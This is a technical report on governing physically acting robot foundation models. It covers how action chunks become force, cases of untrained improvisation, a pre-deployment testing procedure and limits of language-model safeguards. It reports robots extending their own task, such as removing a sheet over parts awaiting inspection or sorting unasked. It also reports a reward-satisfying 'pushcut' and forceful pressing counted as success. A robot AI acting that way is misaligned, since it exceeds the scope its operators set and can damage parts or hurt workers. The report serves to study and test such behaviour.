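# Robots that improvise: limiting the force, scope and autonomy of physically acting AI

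## How a robot model's output becomes physical force

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, pretrained on broad data, that controls robots across many tasks, often after a little extra training for each one. Many are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output robot movements. Robots running such models fold laundry, pack phones and unload dishwashers. When something slips or jams, they sometimes recover with a movement that nobody programmed or showed in the task's training data. These improvised pushes, grips and lifts can also break things or hurt people. Limiting their force requires knowing where in the machine it comes from, so this section follows one command, "put the washer in the tray", from instruction to physical force.

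### From the instruction to an action chunk

The command goes to the robot's policy, the learned function that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent policy from the company Physical Intelligence, a vision-language-action model (VLA) with about five billion parameters. It receives up to four camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and the text. A second model may first split the instruction into subtasks such as "pick up the washer". The largest part of the VLA, a vision-language model adapted for robot control, converts these inputs into internal activations. A smaller network, the action expert, turns those activations into an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the policy outputs at once. In π0.7 a chunk has 50 steps, or one second of motion on most of the company's robots.

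The action expert produces the chunk by flow matching, a method that Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, set out for this kind of policy. During training, developers take a recorded chunk $a^0$ and blend it with random noise $\epsilon$ in some proportion $\tau$:

$$a^\tau = (1-\tau)\,a^0 + \tau\,\epsilon$$

The network learns to predict $\epsilon - a^0$, the direction that leads from the clean chunk to the noise. To generate a movement, it starts from pure noise at $\tau = 1$ and moves against the predicted direction to a clean chunk at $\tau = 0$, in five steps for π0.7. Because the starting noise is random, the same scene and instruction can produce different movements, such as a grasp from the left in one trial and from the right in another, so one good trial is weak evidence that the next will go well.

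The robot usually carries out only part of a chunk before a new one takes over. With π0.7 it executes 15 or 25 of the 50 steps, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at 50 steps a second. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that the planned movement stays the same during that time, whatever the cameras pick up, unless something interrupts or regenerates it. In their example, the model needs 100 milliseconds to compute a chunk and each step lasts 20, so the first step rests on an image 100 milliseconds old and the twenty-fifth on one 580 milliseconds old. If the washer slips early in that interval, the policy's targets still lead to where the washer was.

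If the model computes the next chunk while the arm is still moving, the new movement may not join up with the old one. A common remedy, real-time chunking, starts the next chunk with the movements the robot has already committed to. A chunk can still arrive late, and *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) reports that this can make the motion jump if the software applies the chunk without realigning it. If no steps remain in the queue, that system's controller pauses the robot until a usable chunk arrives.

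### From the chunk to torque and contact

Nothing so far has turned a motor. In most of these systems the chunk is a list of target positions, either for the joints or for the gripper. A low-level controller compares each target with the arm's measured position and computes the torque for every joint. Gao and colleagues write the standard form as

$$u = K\,(q^{\text{des}} - q) + B\,(\dot q^{\text{des}} - \dot q) + f$$

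where $q$ is the measured joint position, $q^{\text{des}}$ the target, and the dotted symbols the corresponding velocities. $K$ is the stiffness, $B$ the damping, and $f$ a correction for gravity, friction or contact loads. The arm behaves roughly as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to the target.

Parés-Morlans and colleagues document every step of this process for a Franka arm in their Stanford laboratory. Their policy outputs small displacements of the gripper 15 times a second. A trajectory generator fills in the gaps to make a smooth path with 1,000 points a second. An impedance controller, which is spring-like, computes the acceleration that would bring the gripper back to that path. Multiplying the acceleration by the arm's effective inertia gives a force at the gripper, and a matrix describing the arm's geometry (the transposed Jacobian) converts the force into joint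 torques.

Contact force arises when something blocks the gripper from reaching its target. Suppose the policy's estimate of the tray's depth is wrong, and the target is one centimetre below the tray's floor. The gripper stops at the floor, and the spring stays stretched by that centimetre. With an illustrative stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the gripper presses with 5 newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram. At 5,000 newtons per metre, it presses with 50. The action chunk is the same in both cases and doesn't specify a force. This is why Gao and colleagues warn that stiff position control can produce excessive forces when the position is wrong, especially when contact changes faster than the policy updates.

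The Stanford team recorded such errors with a force sensor in the robot's wrist. When the arm held a plug slightly out of line with its socket, the force climbed and levelled off at a high value as the plug pressed against the rim. In failed attempts at a key-insertion task, the robot missed the hard stop at the end of the lock and kept pushing. The gripper and the part hide the point of contact from the cameras just when small corrections matter. The unmodified VLA, π0.5, seated the key in 15% of 40 trials. It succeeded in all 40 trials of wiping a whiteboard, which the researchers attributed largely to the underlying compliant controller, because the policy did not have to account for force.

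A force sensor does not solve the problem by itself, because the policy may not receive its readings or may not use them. π0.7 receives images, joint positions and text, but no force readings. Parés-Morlans and colleagues compared three policies that do receive them, and retrained each with random noise in place of the sensor signal. Their own design's success rate on the key task fell from 60% to 5%, so it had been using the signal. One of the two earlier designs showed no significant change on any of the three tasks tested, which suggests it was not using the sensor.

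The layers run at very different speeds. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes a model that keeps 30 seconds of video and other input in memory and outputs trajectories at 100 steps a second. The robot arm in *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) takes 25 steps a second from its policy and, unlike π0.7's robots, finishes every chunk before it queries the model again. The humanoid in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* is at the fast end and has three layers: a slow one that interprets the scene and sequences the subtasks, a policy that sets targets for the whole body, and a controller for balance and contact.

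| System | Movement steps from the policy | What carries them out |
|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, Parés-Morlans and colleagues | 15 Hz | Interpolation and impedance control at 1,000 Hz |
| UR3 arm, *Differentiate-and-Inject* | 25 Hz | Interpolation to the arm's own 125 Hz |
| π0.7, Ai and colleagues | 50 Hz, or 20 Hz on the heavier UR5e arms | A simple position controller |
| Helix 02, Figure | 200 Hz | A learned whole-body controller at 1,000 Hz |

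Even the lowest layer listed for Helix 02 is a neural network. Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, which presumably removed many of the places where an engineer could read a gain and lower it. A fast controller, whether learned or hand-written, corrects errors in following its target but cannot detect a bad target.

### Where the movements come from

Three kinds of training shape a policy. Pretraining fits the network to a very large and varied collection of recordings, without a particular task in mind. Fine-tuning trains it further on a small set of examples from one task or robot. Reinforcement learning has the policy attempt the task and adjusts it towards attempts that earn more reward. This is useful when people can judge an outcome more easily than they can specify the right movement.

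The robotics company Generalist pretrained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of physical activity that people recorded with wearable devices, and used no robot data. The model then needed about one hour of robot data for each task it demonstrated. With the later GEN-1.5, ten training steps on five minutes of examples changed the network's weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist takes this to mean that fine-tuning slightly rearranges knowledge the model already has. If so, a customer who demonstrates one way of placing a washer selects a behavior from a much larger repertoire without removing the rest.

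### How much of the stack a model controls

In the washer example, the VLA sat between the controller and a higher-level model that may break up the instruction. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic, tested several other arrangements, using general-purpose language models on simulated arms and legged robots and on one real four-legged robot. At the lowest level, the language model set motor torques or gripper movements itself, step by step. In other arrangements, it wrote a controller in Python, or designed the training for a new policy and then deployed the result. At the highest level, it instructed a policy that somebody else had already trained.

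The same model's performance depended heavily on how it controlled the robot. When the models moved a simulated arm directly in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, they succeeded between 0 and 5.5% of the time. Success rose sharply for every model when it could supervise a VLA called MolmoAct and accept, edit or replace each proposed movement. For now, the language models are too slow to control legged robots directly. Balancing takes about 83 commands a second, but the models managed one every few seconds, so the team had to pause the simulation while it waited for them.

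On familiar tasks, though, every supervised combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, and one of the strongest models lost points by overriding good proposals. The best supervisors sometimes succeeded on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed, but 36 trials per model is limited evidence.

On the real robot, the language model sent walking commands to a ready-made gait policy. One model saw its target, a table, reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until staff stopped it. Another walked the robot into a small bin and dragged the bin along for a couple of metres. The language model had misread the scene, and the gait policy moved the legs as commanded. Berman and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the level of access as a core part of the system under evaluation, because a small change in tools or control can produce a large change in capability.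 Testing the language model alone would have missed most of what it could do with a competent gait policy.

### A path that engineers know in advance

Conventional industrial robots also have servo loops that turn targets into torque, but the targets come from a program instead of a model's output. The international standard ISO 8373, quoted in IFR's *industrial robots*, defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". The US workplace safety agency OSHA (1987) described the usual programming method, in which a trained operator keys in the steps one at a time on a handheld control box called a teach pendant. During operation, the robot compares its sensor readings with "pretaught information" in its memory, according to OSHA's technical manual.

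So the path exists before the robot moves, and an engineer can run it slowly, measure it, and keep people and loose objects out of its way. Generalist describes industrial robotics since the early 1960s in similar terms, as a history of precision and tight control over the robot's surroundings. A VLA, by contrast, generates its targets a fraction of a second before the motors act on them. Nobody can inspect its recovery from a dropped washer in advance, because the recovery depends on how the washer falls.

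Generalist described the resulting problem in April 2026, when it announced GEN-1. Its robots had shaken bags to settle the contents and reached for falling objects without specific training to do so. The company considered such emergent behaviour, which arises from broad training without anyone aiming for it, a strength and "also at times a liability". It reasoned that success in robotics depends on the task and the workflow, and that the user ultimately defines it. That definition covers what the robot must do and also, "perhaps, more importantly", what it should not do.

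A more skilled robot can still improvise in ways its user would reject. Generalist reports that one way its robot recovers a slipping washer is to push it partway into a slit and use the slit to regain a proper grip. This works well on a bare steel fixture, but on a painted or fragile part it may leave a scratch, and the attempt would still count as a success. The announcement gives success rates of 99% for several tasks but no count of recoveries that a user would have rejected. As a remedy, the company says only that it aims to improve its alignment methods and steer its models towards the behaviour that users want.

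### Force, scope and intervention

Capability governance means deciding, enforcing and checking which of a model's abilities a robot may use, where, with how much force and under whose control. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in a closely related sense. It observes that robot benchmarks measure "capability performance" and rarely "capability governance", and it separates what a system can do from what it may do. For example, a robot that smoothly opens a restricted door has performed well but broken a rule. A companion paper, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), moves the decision about whether, when and how an action may proceed into a layer outside the model, where people can inspect and change the rules without retraining.

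The benchmark's seven dimensions include unauthorised use of a capability, recovery from failure and human override, but not contact force. That omission may be tolerable for software that calls up ready-made skills, but when a robot improvises with its hands, contact force is what does the damage. Force is therefore the first thing capability governance should address. It depends on where the policy places its targets and on the stiffness, speed and torque limits in the lower layers.

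Scope is the set of tasks, objects, tools, places and kinds of contact that the operator permits. Berman and colleagues call for a similar restriction, physical access with clear limits, so that a system can affect some objects and not others. A limit on force cannot replace a limit on scope, or the reverse. A robot that gently places the washer in the wrong tray stays within any force limit. If it rams the washer into the right tray, it is using too much force on a permitted task with a permitted object.

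Intervention concerns who can interrupt, correct or take over from the robot, and how quickly it yields. If a supervisor's "stop" reaches the robot only as text for the policy, it cannot take effect until the next action chunk. For π0.7, that may mean waiting half a second, plus the time the model needs to compute the chunk. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres in that half second. Stopping sooner requires a route to the motors that bypasses the policy, such as a separate safety controller.

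## What robots have improvised, and how to bring it out before deployment

Limits on a robot's scope and force have to cover the movements it invents as well as those it was taught, so whoever sets the limits needs to know what robots have invented so far. The public record is thin: two company announcements, reports from entrants in a simulated household contest, and a few academic experiments. Hardly any of these sources include a count of improvised movements, but together they give a fair idea of what to look for.

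### GEN-1 and GEN-1.5

Generalist compared GEN-1 with its predecessor, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that learned each task without pretraining. It published success rates for three tasks.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

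The slipped washer comes from a different task, kitting, in which the robot collects a set of car parts. GEN-1 ran this task for over an hour without help, but Generalist gives no success rate for it. When the robot has a bad grip on the washer, it can wedge it into a slit, set it down and pick it up again, or adjust it using both hands. Generalist says these movements are well outside the training data but does not report how often each one occurs. GEN-1's training also included reinforcement learning and human guidance, so pretraining may not be the only source of the regrasps.

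GEN-1.5 is more informative, because Generalist reports how little data the model had on each task. In one test, staff placed a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in the model's memory and did not change its weights. The robot succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or pulling money out of a wallet. In another test, staff trained the model on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations) for ten gradient steps, which are small adjustments to the network's weights, and average success rose to 83%.

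The robots improvised when staff changed the scene. Five minutes of demonstrations had taught one model to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. When Generalist gave it a banana, it swept with the banana. When it got a dustpan, it lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl instead of sweeping. Generalist searched the descriptions of almost 1.9 million pretraining scenes for similar examples, and the closest matches were not much like the task. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the behavior was new, because a search of descriptions can miss a movement that nobody described.

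Another model was trained for a single gradient step on putting a block in a bowl. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the model removed the paper first and sometimes put it back afterwards. Other models had learned only to place one block in one bowl, but they sometimes sorted several blocks by colour or category.

The sorting is the difficult case for governance because the robot extended its own task when nothing had gone wrong. An alarm that responds to failures would not have gone off. An observer watching for trouble would have had a reason to look in the other two cases, when the washer slipped and when the paper was in the way. The paper covering the bowl raises a different problem, because in a workplace somebody may have put it there for a reason.

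### Lighter fine-tuning, more improvisation

Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 improvises more often and in more sophisticated ways than GEN-1, and that improvisation is stronger when the model is fine-tuned for fewer gradient steps. The effect of fine-tuning is the company's most important observation for capability governance. Generalist says this is presumably because a lightly fine-tuned model stays closer to its pretraining and can draw on a broader repertoire when the situation departs from the demonstrations. The company gives no counts at different numbers of steps, so the size of the effect is unknown.

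In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took a policy that had learned 117 simulated tasks and fine-tuned it on one new task at a time. With more gradient steps, the policy improved at the new task but got worse at the old ones, and eventually it began to get worse at the new task too. The researchers think it had overfitted to the few demonstrations and could no longer recover from small mistakes that the demonstrations didn't include. This independent result fits Generalist's account, although the experiment measured success, not recovery.

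Their remedy is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

$$\tilde\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this gives the pretrained policy, and at $\alpha = 1$ the fine-tuned one. On real robots, the averaged policies had about 40% higher success than the best earlier fine-tuning methods in unfamiliar versions of the task. If Generalist is right, lowering $\alpha$ should also bring back some improvisation, wanted or not. Yadav and colleagues did not examine which strategies returned.

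Heavy fine-tuning can suppress improvisation, but it has two drawbacks. The policy may lose its ability to recover from errors, so that it keeps pushing or freezes when a part slips. The unwanted abilities may also remain. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that such models retain relevant knowledge of earlier tasks even when learning new tasks has lowered their performance on the earlier ones. A behaviour that disappears during fine-tuning could therefore come back after a later update.

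Companies have a commercial incentive to fine-tune lightly, because five minutes of data and ten steps cost far less than a long training run. The robots that are cheapest to install are therefore also likely to improvise the most. Any record of what a robot did in testing should specify which demonstrations and how many fine-tuning steps produced that version of the policy.

### Retries that nobody demonstrated

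The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a contest in which policies carry out household tasks, such as tidying a bedroom, entirely in a simulator called OmniGibson. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) explains that the contest's data suit a study of untrained recovery because the recorded demonstrations show clean successes and almost no repairs. When a human operator failed at a step, the simulator went back to the start of that step and the operator tried again.

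*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, by a master's student at the University of Toronto, describes a policy that the student's team trained on 22 tasks and that scored 1.78%. After a failed grasp, the simulated humanoid backed up, reoriented itself and tried again. After hitting a door frame, it changed its angle of approach. No demonstration contained these retries, and the team discovered them only by watching evaluation runs. The student does not say how often they occurred, but with such a low score they cannot have rescued many tasks. The account also shows that training statistics can mislead. At one stage the policy predicted held-out recordings very well, but when it ran, the robot jittered in place with an occasional violent jerk.

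In a better comparison, the winning team, Larchenko and colleagues, found that policies trained on a single task never recovered from mistakes, while the same architecture trained on all 50 tasks recovered in various ways, such as picking up fallen objects. However, the robot seldom learned to reopen the gripper after closing it on empty air. The team added a rule that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage where no demonstration closes it. The rule roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where failed grasps were common.

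A year later the contest had 100 tasks. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues report that their new policy attempts recovery more often and with less hesitation, though it was again trained without recovery examples. In one run it put a rubbish bin down too early, then dropped the can in without the usual step of picking the bin up. The team credits the wider range of tasks, but it had also trained the policy for longer, cleaned the data and changed the format of the actions. It did not count recoveries in either year.

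### How regularly recovery appears

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) fine-tuned four policies on 100 demonstrations for each of four tabletop tasks and ran 320 trials on a cheap real robot arm. Whenever something went wrong that the policy might have repaired, they recorded whether it did.

| Policy | Chances to recover | Recoveries | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
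| π0.5 | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| Wall-X | 39 | 8 | 21% |
| ACT (no vision-language pretraining) | 31 | 2 | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 31 | 1 | 3% |

Recovery depended as much on the task as on the policy. π0.5 recovered in 6 of 12 cases when packing several objects into a box, and in none of 8 when sorting blocks by colour. SmolVLA did no better than ACT despite its pretraining, so pretraining alone does not guarantee recovery. Yu and Qiu did not check whether the demonstrations already contained the successful repairs, so their figures cover all recoveries and give only an upper limit on the rate of improvised ones.

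*FLARE* (2026) goes further, describing a "paradoxical lack" of retry capability in existing VLAs, which it traces to the habits and gaps in human demonstrations. It distinguishes retries from resets. A retry is enough when the objects are still in positions the task allows and only the robot's pose is unfamiliar. When the scene itself is unfamiliar, the robot needs a reset, which first restores a workable arrangement. Much of the evidence for spontaneous recovery concerns retries. GEN-1's use of the slit is closer to a reset, and GEN-1 had far more pretraining than any model Yu and Qiu tested.

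Reinforcement learning can produce strategies that were never demonstrated, even when nothing has gone wrong. In *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), every demonstration of one simulated task showed the robot grasping a can, carrying it to a pot and setting it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. The reward depended only on where the can ended up, so pushing it received the same reward as carrying it. The researchers call this a "pushcut" and value its efficiency. A customer might object if pushing scuffed the cans' printed labels, and this could happen on ordinary runs as well as difficult ones.

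Developers should therefore expect a broadly trained policy to recover in ways nobody showed it, but they cannot count on any particular recovery. Nobody has yet published an experiment that counts recoveries at several levels of pretraining or fine-tuning with everything else held constant, which would show how systematic the effect is.

### Recovery trained on purpose

A developer can also teach recovery directly. In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a person with a hand controller watches a policy run. When failure looks imminent, the person takes over and always moves the robot back to a familiar position before completing the current step. The episode then ends, and the recording is added to the training data.

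On hanging a shirt, a task with five stages, this policy succeeded in 78.3% of trials after five hours of data. An earlier system needed about 89 hours of ordinary demonstrations to reach 75% on a similar task. In later rounds of training, success rose roughly in line with the number of recoveries per run. The reasoning is simple: if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

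$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.5$, three attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. The robot may also touch the shirt, the hanger or whatever else is in the way up to three times, and the formula assumes that no failed attempt damages anything.

Trained recovery is attractive for governance because somebody chose its form, in which the robot backs off before trying again. By contrast, Hu and colleagues describe one run of a simulated assembly task in which a policy trained only on full demonstrations kept applying excessive force until the part went in, and the run counted as a success. However, trained recovery does not rule out improvisation, and it takes labour. In 2026, Larchenko and colleagues tried scripted recoveries and human corrections on a few household tasks. They saw modest gains but found no efficient way to extend these methods to 100 tasks.

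A manoeuvre that seems untrained because it is missing from a task's demonstrations may still have been in the policy's pretraining data. *RaC* reports that 3.68% of episodes in a sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot recordings, contained at least one recovery, which is a lot of recoveries in a collection that large. An operator can't inspect all of that data, so the practical baseline for calling a manoeuvre untrained is the task's demonstrations.

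### A procedure for finding improvised behaviour

So far, developers have mostly found these behaviours by chance. Generalist's *physical commonsense*, a post about the earlier GEN-0, describes moments when someone watching the robot says "woah… did you see that?" A deliberate search before deployment can be more thorough.

The tester starts with the demonstrations, listing for each one what touches what, how (grasping, pushing, pressing, sliding), with which hand and tool, and in what order. Anything not on this list counts as new. One person can closely watch fifty demonstrations that last five minutes in total.

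Next, the tester disturbs the task. The GEN-1.5 examples suggest the main types of disturbance, which are swapping a tool, covering the target, adding objects and jamming one in the gripper. The tester should also knock a part loose and remove something normally present in the task. *RePO-VLA* (2026) provides a precedent with a recovery benchmark that injects structured errors in simulation and on real two-armed robots. The tester should repeat each disturbance many times, because the policy may recover differently each time, as GEN-1 did with the washer. The timing should also vary, because a robot partway through an action chunk reacts late.

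Simulation makes it easy to repeat trials. Larchenko and colleagues saved the state of the whole scene every 30 steps so they could restart from just before a failure. They also restored the original scene before each new episode, because an opened cupboard or a moved chair would otherwise carry over. Contact forces still need measuring on the real robot, with its own controller and parts.

If the developer keeps earlier versions of the policy from the same fine-tuning run, the tester can also put those through the same disturbances. Generalist's observation about fine-tuning suggests that they would improvise more, so a few dozen trials might reveal a behaviour that the final version would show once in thousands. Nobody has tested this inference, but the extra trials would take little work.

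The tester then records the peak force and every new contact, tool and strategy, in successful trials as well as failed ones. A success rate alone would not show the excessive force in the *RaC* study or the pushed can in *SimpleVLA-RL*. People who know the work then sort each behaviour into three classes. Wanted behaviour is something the operator would have demonstrated if anyone had thought of it. Tolerable behaviour is acceptable under a stated condition. Forbidden behaviour must not happen even if it completes the task.

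The search continues until new kinds become rare, and a standard estimate from statistics, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives "rare" a number. If $n$ is the number of trials and $Q_1$ the number of kinds that appeared in exactly one of them, the expected number of new kinds in the next trial is about

$$\frac{Q_1}{n}$$

When many behaviours have each been seen only once, more remain to be found. The estimate holds only for further trials with the same mix of disturbances. It applies to finding new behaviours, so bounding how often a known one occurs requires a separate calculation based on repeated trials.

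### The procedure at a parts-kitting station

Suppose a two-armed robot fills trays with a steel washer, a bracket, a painted trim piece and a bag of screws. A worker refills the bins from the other side. The demonstrations show one hand picking up each part and setting it in its slot, with no tools and no contact between parts. The tester chooses ten disturbances, including a nudged washer, a sheet over a bin, a bracket lying across the tray, a screwdriver within reach and a few leftover parts on the table. Twenty repetitions of each give 200 trials. The sorted results might include these:

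| New behaviour | Where something similar has occurred | Class | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the washer down and regrasps it | GEN-1 | Wanted | Gentle, and within the robot's own area |
| Wedges a part into a slit to regrasp it | GEN-1 | Tolerable | Bare steel only; forbidden for painted trim |
| Pushes a part along the table into its slot | *SimpleVLA-RL* | Tolerable | Washer and bracket only |
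| Sweeps up washers with the screwdriver | GEN-1.5, with a banana | Forbidden | A sharp tool near the worker's hands |
| Removes the sheet from a bin | GEN-1.5 | Forbidden | The sheet marks parts that await inspection |
| Sorts leftover parts into the bins | GEN-1.5 | Forbidden | Rejected parts may return to stock |
| Keeps pressing until a part seats | Hu and colleagues | Forbidden | May crack the trim or bend the tray |

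The same movement can fall into different classes depending on the part, as wedging does here, so the tester has to record both the object and the movement. The sorting needs someone from the line as well as the robot's supplier, because removing the sheet looks like competent obstacle clearing to anyone who doesn't know what the sheet means at this plant.

Suppose the 200 trials turned up 14 new kinds of behaviour, four of which appeared only once. The estimate is then 4/200, or one further kind in every 50 disturbed trials. If the station fills 1,000 trays a day and something goes wrong with 20 of them, in much the same ways as in the test, a new kind will turn up every two or three days. The tester should continue, concentrating on the disturbances that produced the one-off behaviours, or the operator should restrict the station until the estimate falls. Removing the screwdriver costs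 nothing and eliminates one forbidden behaviour at once.

### What the catalogue leaves out

The list covers only the disturbances somebody thought to try. *Recova* (2026) says failures create a "long tail" of unusual configurations, in which the robot may have to undo an earlier action or move away from its goal for a while. Two mishaps at once, such as a torn screw bag and a shifted tray, can produce arrangements that are missing from any list of single disturbances. Testers also keep their hands out of the way, so the trials show little about what the robot does when a falling part and a worker's hand arrive in the same place.

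The same kind of behaviour can also involve different amounts of force. "Wedges the washer into a slit" covers both a light touch and a hard shove. Twenty gentle examples do not establish that the next will be gentle, so even a tolerable behaviour needs a force limit that holds whatever the policy does.

The catalogue covers only one version of the policy, and with a model like GEN-1.5 the policy can change in seconds. When Generalist placed two demonstrations in the model's memory, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking out money, the robot performed the two tasks in sequence. In between, it repositioned itself, regrasped and corrected errors with movements that neither demonstration contained. If a shift leader at the kitting station can add a demonstration this way, the robot may start to recover from errors in ways that did not appear in the 200 trials, even though nobody has retrained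 the model.

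## Why safety methods for language models do not carry over unchanged

Language models also produce outputs that nobody anticipated, and their developers have ways of containing them. Some of these methods also work on a robot that improvises, such as one that wedges a washer into a slit. Others depend on the model acting on data and are much less effective when a robot acts on objects, so improvised motion needs some safety methods of its own.

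### Sandbox, rehearsal, delay and rollback

A company that asks a software agent to remove duplicates from its customer database can run the agent on a copy of the database (a sandbox). It can also have the agent list the deletions without making them (a rehearsal), hold the deletions until somebody approves them (delay), and restore a backup if they turn out to be wrong (rollback). These safeguards are dependable because a database is data and can be copied exactly. Robots have a counterpart to each safeguard, but these counterparts are only estimates.

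| Safeguard | Counterpart for a robot | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A fenced cell or a laboratory mock-up | Whether the real station has the same parts, lighting and people |
| Rehearsal | A physics simulator, or a learned model that predicts what the cameras will see | Whether the real washer sticks where the simulated one slides |
| Delay | Holding still while a person decides | Whether everything else holds still too |
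| Rollback | Putting things back | Whether anything has bent, spilled or broken |

Rehearsal is the hardest of these to replace. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) see world models, which are learned prediction models, as a way to test robots in situations too dangerous to stage. They add that these models struggle to predict what they have not seen, and an improvised recovery is often new to them. Rehearsing on the real robot is more realistic, but they call real-world safety testing "unsafe by definition".

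Waiting for a supervisor's approval does not work when objects are already moving. A part that rolls off an 80-centimetre table hits the floor in 0.4 seconds, which is too fast for a supervisor to approve a catch and less time than π0.7 may spend on one action chunk before starting the next.

Some of a robot's mistakes cannot be rolled back. A worker can gather up spilled screws but cannot undo a scratch on a painted part or a crushed finger. A bad software update is also harder to undo in robots than in language models. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research laboratory for robot safety, point out that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require physical work in many warehouses, hospitals and homes.

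The difference is a matter of degree, though, because an email can't be unsent, while a robot that puts a bracket in the wrong slot can usually pick it up again. The argument that safeguards are lost is strongest for movements that are fast, forceful or close to people.

### The same movement can be safe or harmful

A chatbot filter can check a reply before the user sees it, and some replies, such as instructions for building a bomb, are dangerous in almost any conversation. An action chunk, which is a list of target positions for the robot, reveals much less about the danger. The same list can move an empty gripper, a screwdriver or a four-kilogram casting, through empty air or into somebody's forearm. The harm depends on mass, speed, contact and who is nearby, but the list gives only the approximate speed.

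Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives the example of pouring hot water, which is safe to do into a mug but not onto a hand. The right behaviour can also change over time in the same place. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a hallway that a robot should cross differently when it is crowded or there is an emergency than when it is empty.

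In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how far VLAs take such context into account. They paired safe and hazardous tasks that need nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray and putting it on a cooktop. They trained four policies on the safe tasks only. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the hazardous ones.

The researchers repeated the test on a real Franka arm with π0, a predecessor of π0.7. π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the matching hazardous ones. In the hazardous version of one task, it handed an object unsafe for babies to a soft mannequin representing a baby in 82 of 100 trials.

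Completion rates understate the problem, because a policy that fails through clumsiness can look cautious. In simulation, π0 completed the hazardous tasks 33% of the time but got close to completing them 61% of the time. It often failed only because it dropped or misaligned something at the end.

The experiment also shows that an estimate can be good enough to act on, since the real arm had the same fault as the simulated one. However, the simulator only had to predict whether the policy would go ahead with a task, which depends much less on friction and contact than the outcome of wedging a washer does.

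### Action safety, decision safety and human-centred safety

A robot can be unsafe in ways that call for different remedies. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, distinguish three senses of safety:

- Action safety means keeping motion within physical limits, such as no collision and no excessive force. Engineers can often write these limits down as a set of states the robot must avoid, and they have decades of methods for doing so.
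- Decision safety means choosing an action that is right in its context. Kim and colleagues' examples include not placing a soft toy on a hot stove, which a robot could do without colliding with anything.
- Human-centred safety means that people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over a long period of working with it.

At the kitting station from the previous section, the robot violates action safety if it rams a trim piece into its slot. It violates decision safety if it lifts the sheet off a bin of parts awaiting inspection, even gently. It could compromise human-centred safety if it reaches slowly over to the worker's side for a dropped screw. The reach may be useful and within every physical limit, but a worker who doesn't expect it may put a hand in the way.

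The boundary between action safety and decision safety is blurred. Sinha and colleagues place hazards on a spectrum, according to how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to appear. A collision causes harm immediately, whatever the objects are for, whereas a blanket left on a space heater may not catch fire until long after the robot has gone.

Checking a robot's plan is not enough. A robot may correctly plan to pick up a bag of crisps and then crush them in its grip. It may also state a sensible plan and do something else. Developers often monitor a language model's written reasoning, but a monitor that read only a robot's plan would miss both failures.

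Human-centred safety is particularly hard to reconcile with improvisation. Researchers call a motion legible if an observer can infer its goal early, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. According to Sinha and colleagues, developers train most robot foundation models for task performance rather than for how people perceive the motion. A worker who has watched a robot place five hundred washers the same way will expect the same motion for the next one. If something goes wrong and the robot improvises a recovery, its motion will not match what the worker expects.

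### Unwritten norms, counterfactuals and intent

Decision safety is difficult partly because the rules are hard to write down in full. Sinha and colleagues note that a person who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects, without saying so, that it will not mix bleach with ammonia. A robot also should not hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such constraints. The kitting station has some that appear in no public text, such as what the sheet means.

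Large models have learned many general norms from text, but applying them to a scene is harder than stating them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on short written scenarios based on hospital injury reports. Three of the best models averaged 92.3% at naming the most likely injury, but the top models scored 74% at judging whether a proposed action would raise or lower the risk.

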